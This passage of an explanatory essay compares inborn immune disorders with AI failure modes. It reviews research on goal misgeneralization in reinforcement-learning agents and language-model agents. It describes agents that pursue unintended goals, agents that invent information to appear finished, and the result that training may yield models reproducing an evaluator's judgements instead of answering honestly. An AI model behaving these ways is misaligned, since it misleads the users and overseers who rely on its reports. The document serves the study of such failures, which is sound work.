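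The true rate is therefore uncertain, but selection is unlikely to explain the whole overlap. The French researchers put the risk at ten or more times that of the general population. Even if selection had doubled their figure, the risk would still be at least five times as high.

### Why half a part can be worse than none

Infants with severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) have almost no working T cells and die of infection unless treated. One cause is the loss of RAG1 or RAG2, genes for an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA to give each T cell and B cell its receptor. Without a working enzyme, neither kind of cell can mature, which causes classical SCID.

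Some mutations leave the enzyme partly working, so a few T cells develop. The patient may then have leaky SCID, in which T cells are scarce, or Omenn syndrome, in which a few families of T cells multiply and invade the skin and other organs, typically causing a red, scaling rash.

In the 2021 series, autoimmune disease affected 2 of 14 patients with classical SCID and 10 of 15 with the partial forms. Surprisingly, the patients with more immune function had autoimmune disease more often. However, six of the 15 patients with partial forms had Omenn syndrome, and all six counted as autoimmune because of their skin disease, which is nearly part of the syndrome's definition. Without them, the comparison is 4 of 9 against 2 of 14. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, by Fisher's exact test.

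The 2025 cohort is more convincing. Excluding Omenn syndrome, Tahiat and colleagues found autoimmune disease in 2 of 41 patients with classical SCID and 8 of 19 with leaky SCID. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. *The genetic landscape of RAG deficiency* (Belaid, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in the same direction at another Algiers hospital, with autoimmune disease in 3 of 78 patients with classical SCID and 3 of 11 with the mildest form of RAG deficiency.

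Early death could also explain this pattern, since a baby who dies of pneumonia has had little time to develop autoimmune disease. Of the 128 patients in Belaid's cohort, 89.1 per cent died, mainly because hardly any could get a stem cell transplant.

Experiments on mice avoid this problem. Lui, Hoenig and colleagues (2023), in *A partial human LCK defect causes a T cell immunodeficiency*, describe two brothers with few T cells, repeated infections and chronic diarrhoea. Both had a faulty version of LCK, an enzyme that relays the signal when a T cell's receptor finds its antigen. The researchers bred mice with the brothers' mutation, which leaves LCK partly working, and compared them with mice that had no LCK. Both strains had very few T cells, and their regulatory T cells were too few and worked poorly in laboratory tests. By 20 weeks of age, only the mice with partly working LCK had inflamed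 intestines.

The difference seems to come from what the remaining T cells could do. When stimulated, T cells with the faulty LCK multiplied more than T cells with none, though much less than healthy ones. Lui's team prevented the inflammation in two ways. In some mice they destroyed the CD4 T cells, the group that includes helper T cells, from the age of four weeks, and in others they added regulatory T cells from healthy mice. The disease therefore seems to require both T cells that can still attack and regulators too weak to stop them.

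A simple formula shows why damage can be worst in the middle:

damage = a × (1 − r)

Here a is the strength of the attack and r is the share of it that regulation holds back. The numbers below are invented.

| State of the part | Attack (a) | Regulation (r) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly working | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.285 |
| Healthy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The peak appears only because a partial loss weakens regulation more than it weakens attack. If regulation stayed at 0.99 while attack fell to 0.30, damage would drop to 0.003. A partial loss is therefore not always worse than a total loss, depending on what else relies on the affected part.

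*Treatment of Pediatric Acute Graft-versus-Host Disease* attributes the poor immune regulation in RAG deficiency to faulty development in the thymus. Young T cells and the lining of the thymus depend on each other to mature, so when few T cells develop, the lining stays stunted. It then displays too few of the body's own antigens to weed out dangerous T cells, and too few regulatory T cells form. As a result, the few T cells that leave the thymus have hardly been tested for reactions against the body.

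The mouse evidence is incomplete. When Lui's team moved CD4 T cells from mice with the faulty LCK into mice that had no T cells, the recipients did not develop bowel disease. The team thinks the transferred cells failed to multiply. It also suspects that harmless gut bacteria provoke the attack, but has not tested this in germ-free animals.

### Four genes, step by step

Single-gene diseases make it possible to follow a fault from the broken part to the illness.

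Cells in the lining of the thymus use the gene *AIRE* to make small amounts of proteins that normally belong to other organs, such as the adrenal glands, so that the thymus can test developing T cells against them. Without AIRE, the thymus lacks these proteins, so T cells that can attack the adrenal glands survive and enter the blood. The resulting disease, APECED, has three classic features, and doctors diagnose it when a patient has at least two of them. Two of the features are failure of the adrenal glands and failure of the parathyroid glands, as Elamine and colleagues describe. The third is a chronic yeast infection, so even this textbook case of misdirection usually involves some loss of defence.

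In people with *FOXP3* mutations, the thymus may remove self-reactive T cells normally, but the regulatory T cells that should restrain any that escape don't develop or work properly. This causes IPEX, a disease in which bowel trouble typically begins at about six months of age. Many patients also develop eczema and type 1 diabetes.

The protein CTLA-4 restrains T cells by stripping neighbouring cells of the molecules that deliver the second signal T cells need. Most of the harmful mutations cut the amount of CTLA-4 by about half, according to *Different Apples, Same Tree*. Overactive T cells then invade the organs. Rae, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *Autoimmunity/inflammation in a monogenic primary immunodeficiency cohort*, cite earlier work that found bowel disease in up to 78 per cent of patients and lung disease in 66 per cent. Some patients also have low antibody levels, which leave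 them open to infection, so a CTLA-4 defect can produce autoimmunity and immunodeficiency in the same person. A drug that substitutes for the missing CTLA-4 can help. The amount of protein alone doesn't determine who falls ill, though, because *An Activating Janus Kinase-3 Mutation* notes that the same mutations occur in people with no symptoms.

Killer T cells use a protein called perforin to make holes in an infected cell, through which they deliver enzymes that make it self-destruct. A killer cell without perforin can still find its target and attach to it, but the target survives and goes on stimulating the killer cell. The killer cell keeps releasing cytokines, which activate other immune cells called macrophages and start the feedback loop of a cytokine storm. This life-threatening form is called haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH). In a healthy response, killing the infected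 cell also ends the stimulation, so a killer cell that can't kill also loses this way of ending its response.

One of the 16 patients in the study by Rae and colleagues had a defect in a related gene, STXBP2, which killer cells need in order to release perforin. The patient first fell ill with HLH, then developed abnormal antibody levels and an autoimmune attack on a type of white blood cell. All three kinds of failure in this patient began with the same defective gene.

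### Which level does the label describe?

A boy with IPEX has a defective gene, his regulatory T cells have lost an ability, and his immune system as a whole responds vigorously to the wrong target. All three descriptions are correct, but they put him in two different rows of the proposed pairing.

A defect in T cell development can damage both the body's ability to recognise many different microbes and its tolerance of itself, so one patient can have immunodeficiency and autoimmunity together. Bacchetta and Notarangelo (2013) write in *Immunodeficiency with Autoimmunity* that this combination may look like a paradox. It does if we imagine immunity as a single scale from weak to strong, because nobody could be at both ends. The paradox mostly disappears if we treat attack and restraint as separate functions.

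Overactivity at the level of the gene can cause a loss of ability at the level of the patient. Some mutations make the gene STAT1 overactive, and patients who have them are less able to fight yeast and suffer from chronic infections. Two of the four such patients in the 2025 Algerian cohort also had autoimmune disease of a gland.

Agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose a camera in the training kitchens classifies each plate as clean or dirty, but its lens is so smeared that it classifies every plate as dirty. The robot therefore earns a point even when it loads a clean plate, and it learns to load everything. Is this a capability failure or goal misdirection?

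The fault is a capability failure in the scoring camera, which can't tell clean from dirty, and goal misdirection in the robot, because that label applies whatever the cause. The two labels don't contradict each other because they apply to different systems.

Whether a repair helps also depends on when the faulty part does its work. Wiping the lens after training does not change the robot's learned goal, just as restoring AIRE in an adult would not remove the T cells that had already left the thymus. FOXP3 is different because the body needs regulatory T cells throughout life. The nearest counterpart to a FOXP3 fault is damage to a separate reward model that an agent consults before every decision. If the damage makes clean plates score as highly as dirty ones, the agent is misdirected for as long as the damage lasts, and a repair should help at once.

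A broken part that only supplies facts, however, causes a capability failure. If the robot wants to load dirty plates but its dirt sensor is stuck on "dirty", it has the right goal and bad information, although an observer would see the same clean plates go into the dishwasher. The distinction is clear for a robot built from separate components. In a single neural network, the same connections may help both to recognise a dirty plate and to make the agent care about it, and there may be no fact about which of the two has failed.

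Engineers can use the label for the whole agent to judge whether extra skill, such as a better gripper, would do harm, wherever the fault began, and the label for the part to decide what to repair. Lui's mice show why both labels matter, since adding missing regulatory T cells prevented a misdirected attack, although the proposed pairing put that remedy in a different row.

### Should we keep the split?

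Immunologists have dropped some of their own distinctions between diseases. In 2017 they officially replaced "primary immunodeficiency" with "inborn errors of immunity", because "deficiency" no longer described what many patients had. *Chemical cartography identifies potential mechanistic, diagnostic, and therapeutic opportunities in RAG deficiency* treats leaky SCID and the later, milder form of RAG deficiency as a single group, because their symptoms overlap and doctors found them hard to tell apart.

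A patient's mutation doesn't reliably predict the form of the disease either. In the cohort of Belaid and colleagues, patients with an identical RAG1 mutation had three different forms. *Clinical, Immunological, and Molecular Variability of RAG Deficiency* found such differences even within families, and suggests that infections may trigger the autoimmune disease. If one fault can lead to any of several illnesses, a doctor can infer little about the fault from the kind of illness.

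Treatment is perhaps the best argument for dropping the split. A stem cell transplant replaces the faulty immune system and can cure the infections and the autoimmune disease together. In the same study of 22 patients with RAG deficiency, 18 had a transplant, which brought lasting control of autoimmune or inflammatory disease in 12. A doctor who can replace the whole system doesn't need to decide which kind of failure it had. Retraining an agent from scratch would be a similar remedy, if the new training didn't repeat the old mistake.

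But many patients can't have a transplant, and for them the distinction matters a great deal. Steroids calm an autoimmune attack but weaken an already poor defence against infection. Donated antibodies help against infection, but a patient whose T cells are attacking the bowel needs other treatment too. The kinds of failure are also far from randomly mixed. In the European registry, infection was the only problem recorded at onset for 61.8 per cent of patients, and immune dysregulation was the only one for 11.1 per cent. Some diseases stay close to one kind for life, as agammaglobulinaemia usually does.

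On balance, the split between lost ability, a wrong target and runaway growth is worth keeping, but as three separate questions rather than mutually exclusive categories. The answer to more than one can be yes, and each answer needs to be tied to a specific part or system. This means we can no longer expect a single diagnosis to identify a single remedy.

It also means that finding one fault doesn't rule out another. Imagine a robot that can't see glass and has also learned to load whatever is on the table. In a house with only glass plates it loads nothing, and its owners see only a capability failure. The wrong goal does no harm because the robot can't act on it, just as a baby with classical SCID seldom has autoimmune disease because too little of the immune system works to mount an attack. If an engineer fits a better camera, the robot will start loading clean plates as well as dirty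 ones, and the owners will be able to see the second fault.

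## Can behaviour alone separate a wrong goal from a lost ability?

The family with the glass plates could see that their robot loaded nothing, but not why. Most people dealing with a failing agent can likewise observe only its behaviour. Researchers have studied how much behaviour reveals about why an agent fails, mostly in simple video games, where they know the reward exactly and can change one feature of the world at a time.

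### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward in the game. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

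The researchers counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. They then trained more agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin's position was random. A share of 2 per cent greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Even at 2 per cent, the agent had little incentive to learn about the coin, since always ignoring it would have lost at most 0.2 of a possible 10 points per level on average.

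In one maze experiment, a mouse agent learned to reach cheese in the top right corner, and it still went there after the researchers moved the cheese. In another, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the way to the gem led through the red line). Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted lines.

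The researchers also built the maze of keys and chests that Ngo and colleagues use as their example. The agent kept collecting keys it no longer needed, which looks like a wrong goal. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys the player already holds. Mistaking these pictures for keys it could collect looks like a missing ability.

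### Agent or device?

People readily see purpose where there is none, so Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of the situations a system passed through and the moves it made. The system may be an agent that pursues some reward, or a device that responds to each observation by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does.

1. List the rewards that the system might be pursuing. For each reward R, calculate p(τ | R), the probability of the trajectory τ if an agent were pursuing R. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to rewards that seemed more plausible beforehand. The result is p_agt(τ).
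2. List the possible devices and do the same for them. The result is p_dev(τ).
3. If p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over the test trajectories, treat the system as goal-directed.
4. Check the training reward. A goal-directed system that earns little has a misgeneralized goal. A system that earns little and isn't goal-directed has failed in capability.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and a device could respond only to the type of square in front of it.

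| Policy | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The middle columns are negative logarithms, so a lower figure means a better explanation. For the policy with the wrong goal, the figures are 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device. If these are natural logarithms, its path is about 8 million times as probable for an agent as for a device. Neither explains the capability failure well, but the device explains it slightly better, with odds of about 14 to 1 against an agent. The policy with the wrong goal and the policy that works everywhere both score 0.9999, so telling them apart requires the reward in step 4.

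These were easy cases, because the researchers scripted the paths rather than taking them from trained agents. The policy with the wrong goal always took the shortest route to the old goal, while the incapable one moved at random unless it crossed a route it had memorized. Real failures are seldom this clear. The robot that can't grip glass plates still heads for the table and reaches for them, so it would probably be classed as an agent, yet it earns no reward. If we took steps 3 and 4 literally, we would conclude that it had a misgeneralized goal, even though it is pursuing what its designers wanted. The researchers' informal definition avoids this mistake because it requires the agent to appear to pursue a *different* reward. To apply it, an investigator has to work out which reward best explains the path, not only whether some reward does.

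Simple habits cause the opposite problem. A quarter of the devices in this set-up respond to an empty square by stepping right, so a device explains a straight walk to the right quite well. The CoinRun agent also mostly moves right, apart from jumping and dodging, but the researchers did not run the test on it. They acknowledge that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

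### Does a wrong goal require the ability to pursue the right one?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new situation, the agent has the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal but its behaviour achieves a different goal instead. On the paper's provisional definition, an agent has an ability if its designers can tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch.

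One agent in their paper failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they restored the view but swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than random movement would have. A score well below chance is good evidence that behaviour is systematic, but it doesn't prove that the goal is wrong, because an agent whose camera swapped left and right could also systematically move away from its target.

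Shah and colleagues also describe an imaginary flight-booking assistant, and the two definitions conflict in a variation on this example. The assistant learns from Alice's past choices how much weight to give to price, number of stops and night flying. Its designers can adjust those three weights, but they can't make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no way to count them. Suppose Alice wants the trip with the fewest daytime flights, and in all her past bookings that was also the cheapest trip. The assistant learns to book the cheapest trip. Next month it books the cheapest trip again, which this time has three daytime flights.

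This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the assistant competently pursues low prices but does badly by Alice's standard. It is a capability failure under the stricter definition, because no quick tuning could have made the assistant do what she wanted. If misdirection and lost ability are separate questions, the assistant has both problems. An engineer can still use the stricter definition to see that adjusting the weights won't be enough and that the assistant needs a new input.

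The CoinRun agent is harder to classify under this definition. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins everywhere, so this kind of network can learn the task. But these were new agents, as were those trained with 2 per cent of coins moved. Neither team took a finished agent that ignored coins and measured how quickly it could learn to collect them.

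One way to measure what an agent *can* do, separately from what it does, comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. A model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was imprecise. In a separate exercise, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. From its errors there, the researchers simulated the tower it would build if it made full use of its skill. They then calculated a score for goal-directedness:

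GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-skill result − random result)

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower by using its skill fully. If it builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores 0.5, because that height is halfway between the two. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 by making full use of what skill it has. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

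A low score is evidence that a model isn't using a skill it has, which behaviour on the main task alone couldn't reveal. It doesn't identify any other goal the model might be pursuing. A low score could also mean that the model has each skill but can't combine them, which would be a capability failure.

### Ignoring the coin or failing to recognize it

Langosco and colleagues mostly describe the CoinRun agent as having the wrong goal, but they also suggest in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which is a different fault. An agent with the first fault could detect coins anywhere in the picture but choose its moves without regard to them. An agent with the second would never have learned to detect coins, because it didn't need to in training. Both would run to the right in every level, so testing them on more levels wouldn't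 tell them apart.

An experimenter can at least check whether the coin affects behaviour. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been picking up visible coins only by running into them. That result fits both imaginary agents. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to coins would. If the coin did attract their agent slightly, the agent must have been able to detect it sometimes, so its failure wasn't purely a failure to recognise the coin.

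In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) objected more generally that the known examples showed only behaviour, and that nobody could tell from behaviour what goal, if any, a system had learned. Hadshar's example is a program for diagnosing skin cancer that had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. Shah and colleagues interpret this as competent pursuit of the wrong goal, detecting rulers. Hadshar points out that the same program will fail to predict malignancy on more varied photographs, so it can be described just as accurately as a failure of capability.

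A wrong goal and a lost ability can be hard to separate because they can be two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose an antibody formed against a parasite also binds a pollen protein of similar shape. We can say that it binds the wrong target or that it can't distinguish the two molecules, but both statements describe the same fact about its shape. Similarly, for the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line, "it goes for yellow things" and "it can't tell a yellow gem from a yellow line" could both describe the same connections in its network.

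The immune system has steps between recognition and attack, such as the second signal and restraint by regulatory T cells, so an immunologist can examine the receptor and the restraint separately. A single neural network may not keep recognition and choice apart.

To look for such a separation, one could briefly retrain the agent with the coin in a new role, such as marking which of two routes to the right is a dead end. An agent that already detects coins should learn to use this clue much faster than one that doesn't. The difference would be a matter of degree, and measuring it would require changing the agent as well as observing it.

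### Different targets within one agent

Looking inside an agent can also mislead. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the actor learns to make moves that lead to high estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Someone who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall.

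The researchers checked this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and the designers wanted "get the coin". The actor and critic share the network's image-processing layers, so the disagreement doesn't come from one of them receiving a better picture.

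So there may be no single answer to what an agent's goal is. This agent's behaviour was a better guide to what it would do next than its critic, the part designed to estimate value. Correcting only the critic's estimates after training would not change how the actor runs through a level.

Agents that plan can have another kind of mixed failure, in which they pursue the wrong target because they can't judge what is possible. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studied agents that generate their own targets while planning, and found that most blindly trusted these targets even when they were impossible to reach. Performance improved significantly when Zhao added a component that estimates whether a target is feasible. Here, supplying a missing ability corrected the misdirection, much as adding regulatory T cells did in the mice with faulty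 LCK.

### When training fits several goals

The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin because "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same moves in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this goal-environment ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training situations are ambiguous between two goals if the goals have exactly the same best policies in every one of those situations.

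They prove a general result about training that is ambiguous between the intended goal, U, and another goal, V. Suppose that in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for V does very badly by U. An agent that always pursues V is still optimal throughout training, so a training method that is equally likely to produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce this one. In the new situation, the agent will pursue V competently and do very badly by U.

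The paper's main concern is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things that its trainers can't check. One of its examples is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose that every label in training is right. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would think. These come apart only when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove two things about this kind of case:

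- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that is indifferent between optimal agents *may* produce one that reproduces those judgements.

In the second case, perfect feedback doesn't guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will go wrong, though, and its assumptions are idealized. It assumes that agents are optimal, that agents and developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real methods favour some solutions, for example because a pattern is simpler for the network to learn. This bias could help or harm,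 and in CoinRun it favoured going to the end of the level.

The experiments also show that an agent can learn a wrong goal without ambiguity in this strict sense. In CoinRun, moving 2 per cent of the coins removed the ambiguity and was enough to change the outcome for most levels. In the cheese maze, however, the mouse still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region near the corner, and stopped only when the region became quite large. Collecting keys was never equivalent to opening chests, even in training, since a key earned nothing until the agent used it. Real agents aren't optimal, so a goal can survive training if it does well there without being optimal.

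An investigator needs to find situations in which the possible goals call for different actions. For the household robot, a clean plate on the table is one, but the designers of the fifty mock kitchens did not think of it. Repeating the training situations won't help, even a million times.

### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs in language-model agents

People usually give language-model agents their goals in words, so an investigator knows what the agent was told to do, though the instruction may be vague. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) studies agents that use software tools for email, calendars and files. A user who writes "take care of this email" might want the agent to summarize it, answer it or delete it. In wrong-tool selection, the agent picks a tool that doesn't suit its goal. In wrong-goal execution, every step is valid but the result isn't what the user wanted.

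Researchers tested seven language models on 120 tasks, 40 of which had ambiguous requests. On those 40 tasks, a system that always acted on its best guess about the goal reached the wrong goal in 46.8 per cent of runs, while a system that could ask for clarification reached the wrong goal in 2.1 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct goal, no runs reached the wrong goal and 99.3 per cent succeeded. This last result is the best evidence that the models already had the ability to do the tasks, because they needed only the correct goal to succeed in nearly every run.

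Babu and Shukla had recorded the intended goal of each task in advance and simulated the tools, so they knew which kind of failure had occurred. People investigating a real accident often don't know this. "Wrong goal" may also not be the right name. If the agent aims to do whatever the user wants, and deletes the email because it misunderstood the request, it has the right goal but a false belief about the user.

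A false belief can make a well-directed agent look misdirected, as with the robot whose dirt sensor was stuck. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish false beliefs from misdirection by finding out what an agent believed. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid that it could see in full, as text. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The predictions formed a map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it, with up to about three quarters of the squares correct.

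On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of failures came from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the figure needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to its goal, so many wrong moves would count as right even on a map with the goal in a random place. Averaged across grid sizes, the true grid also accounts for the model's moves better overall than the decoded map does (86.9 against 82.5 per cent). When the researchers made simple changes directly to the model's internal activity, its behaviour did not reliably change, so the decoded map may not be what guides its moves.

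The same study tested a language-model version of the surplus keys by putting a useless key in a maze with no door. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because that is what they usually mean in games. The model's moves would look the same whether it had a leftover goal of collecting keys or mistakenly believed it would need the key.

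*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorts more than 3,600 failed runs into problems with tool use, logic and "alignment", which covers both pursuing the wrong objective and inventing information to finish a task. When the judge that sorted the runs repeated the work, its new labels matched the first set almost perfectly (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement). The labels are therefore consistent, but they may still be wrong. An agent that invents a missing file may be aiming to appear finished, or it may have mistakenly concluded that the file exists.

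*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a more direct method for agents that navigate by sight and written instructions. The method replaces the output of one ability in a failed run with the correct output, to test whether an error in that ability caused the failure. Bruton's injections followed the same logic. If an agent still goes to the wrong place when all its perceptions and calculations are correct, a wrong goal becomes the leading explanation.

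### Which failures an observer can tell apart

Whether behaviour is enough depends on which two explanations an investigator is trying to separate.

| Possible explanations | Is watching enough? | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Aimless breakdown or competent pursuit of another end | Usually | Seeing whether the agent reliably reaches some other result |
| Two goals that both fit the training | Only in the right situation | A test in which they call for different actions |
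| Wrong goal or false belief | Sometimes | Correcting the agent's information |
| Wrong goal or inability to recognize the target | Often not | Brief retraining, or examining the network |
| Goal misgeneralization or reward hacking | No | Reading the reward formula |

Correcting an agent's information works only if the agent uses the correction. Suppose an engineer replaces the stuck dirt sensor with a good one and the robot keeps loading clean plates. The robot may have the wrong goal, or it may have learned to ignore a sensor whose reading never changed. The engineer can check by giving the robot another task that depends on the sensor, such as choosing between a quick wash and a long one. If the robot chooses the right wash but still loads clean plates, a wrong goal is the much more likely explanation.

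## Is a cytokine storm an unstable feedback loop?

The proposal pairs a cytokine storm with control instability because cytokines activate white blood cells, which release more cytokines. But a loop that feeds itself can still be stable, depending on its loop gain, the factor by which one pass round the loop multiplies a disturbance.

### How large can a stable response get?

The simplest feedback loop follows one rule:

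next level = gain × present level + input

Suppose the level is the amount of a cytokine in the blood, and the input is what a trigger such as a virus adds on each pass. With a gain of 0.5 and a constant input of 1, the level goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. Once it has settled, another pass changes nothing, so the level equals gain × level + input. Rearranging gives

settling level = input / (1 − gain)

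The cytokine level settles at 20 times the input when the gain is 0.95, but it never settles when the gain is 1.05, because each unit of cytokine then more than replaces itself.

| Gain | After 10 passes | After 50 passes | After 100 passes | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 209 | 2,610 | No limit |

A loop is stable if a small disturbance dies away, which here requires a gain between −1 and 1. (The robot's tray of stoneware was unstable, with a gain of −1.5, which was negative because each tilt went the opposite way from the last.) Stability therefore puts no fixed limit on the size of a response. The loop with a gain of 0.95 is stable but responds ten times as strongly as the loop with a gain of 0.5. Its response also fades slowly, taking about 14 passes to fall by half once the input stops. Someone who saw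 only the first ten passes, with some error in each measurement, could easily mistake it for the loop that grows forever.

In a real immune system the gain probably changes with the level. Suppose the gain is 0.5 below a level of 10 and 1.5 from there upwards, the cells can't produce more than 30, and there is no continuing input. A brief push to 9 dies away, through 4.5 and 2.25, towards zero. A push to 11 leads to 16.5, then 24.75, then 30, where the level stays. This system is bistable, meaning it has two stable states with a threshold between them. To end the inflammation, something has to push the level back below 10.

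### Six healthy men

Some of the best data on a cytokine storm come from a drug trial in London on 13 March 2006. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that binds CD28, the receptor through which T cells receive their second signal. It stimulates T cells so strongly that they respond without binding their antigen. In animals it had mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, with no detectable toxicity. Its manufacturer hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune disease.

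*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which six healthy men each received one dose of the antibody over three to six minutes, and two others received a placebo. After about an hour, five of the six had severe headaches. After about four hours their blood pressure fell. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. They all survived, but the two most seriously ill needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

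Doctors measured the men's cytokines one hour and four hours after the dose. The median level of TNF-alpha, which promotes inflammation, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL) to 1,760 and then to 4,676. Interferon-gamma, which activates macrophages, rose from 7.1 to 43.9 and then to at least 5,000.

TNF-alpha rose by about 1,760 pg/mL in the first hour and by less than 1,000 an hour over the next three. This slowing may be partly an artefact, since the test couldn't measure levels above 5,000 pg/mL. Interferon-gamma rose by only 37 pg/mL in the first hour and by more than 1,600 an hour after that. A gain above 1 would produce this acceleration, but so would a delay of an hour or two before cells start making interferon. Treatment can't explain either pattern, because the men received their first steroids after about five and a half hours.

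### A storm from stable equations

Yiu, Graham and Stengel (2012), in *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm*, modelled nine cytokines from this trial. They began by giving each cytokine its own equation:

acceleration = −a × level − b × rate of change

The level behaves like a weight on a spring in thick oil. The constant a sets the strength of the pull back towards normal, and b sets the damping, which resists movement. The drug enters the model only as a push at the start. The researchers chose a, b and the size of the push to fit the men's median levels over five days.

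For TNF-alpha, the shove is an initial rise of 32,821 pg/mL per day, and the rate constant for the return to normal is 2.63 per day. With t in days, the solution is

level = 32,821 × t × e^(−2.63t)

The level rises at first because t grows, and later falls because the exponential shrinks faster than t grows. It peaks at t = 1/2.63, or 0.38 days, about nine hours after the dose. The peak is 32,821 / (2.63 × e), or about 4,600 pg/mL. The level is about 2,370 pg/mL after one day, 340 after two days and 37 after three.

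A mode is a pattern of change with its own rate of growth or decay. Every mode in the nine single-cytokine models is stable, meaning that any disturbance eventually dies away. TNF-alpha still reaches more than a thousand times its starting level, so the model shows that a storm doesn't require an unstable loop. The fit can't show whether the men's immune systems were stable.

One reason is that the researchers assumed that a and b were positive, which makes the equation's solution return to rest whatever the data. Even without that assumption, an equation with fixed constants would have to be stable to fit levels that rose and then fell back to normal. An unstable loop whose gain later dropped could produce the same rise and fall. For example, a level that grows by 50% on each of ten passes and then halves on each of the next ten rises from 1 to about 58, then falls below 0.1.

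The gain may well have dropped in these men. Besides the early steroids, they received a much stronger steroid after about 16 hours. From the second day, they also received an antibody that blocks the receptor for interleukin-2, a cytokine that makes T cells multiply. The median count of lymphocytes (mainly T cells and B cells) in their blood had also fallen by 97 per cent within eight hours, from 1,860 to 60 per cubic millimetre. Suntharalingam and colleagues couldn't tell whether the missing cells had died or moved into other tissues. If they had died, the storm might have subsided partly because few lymphocytes were left to sustain it.

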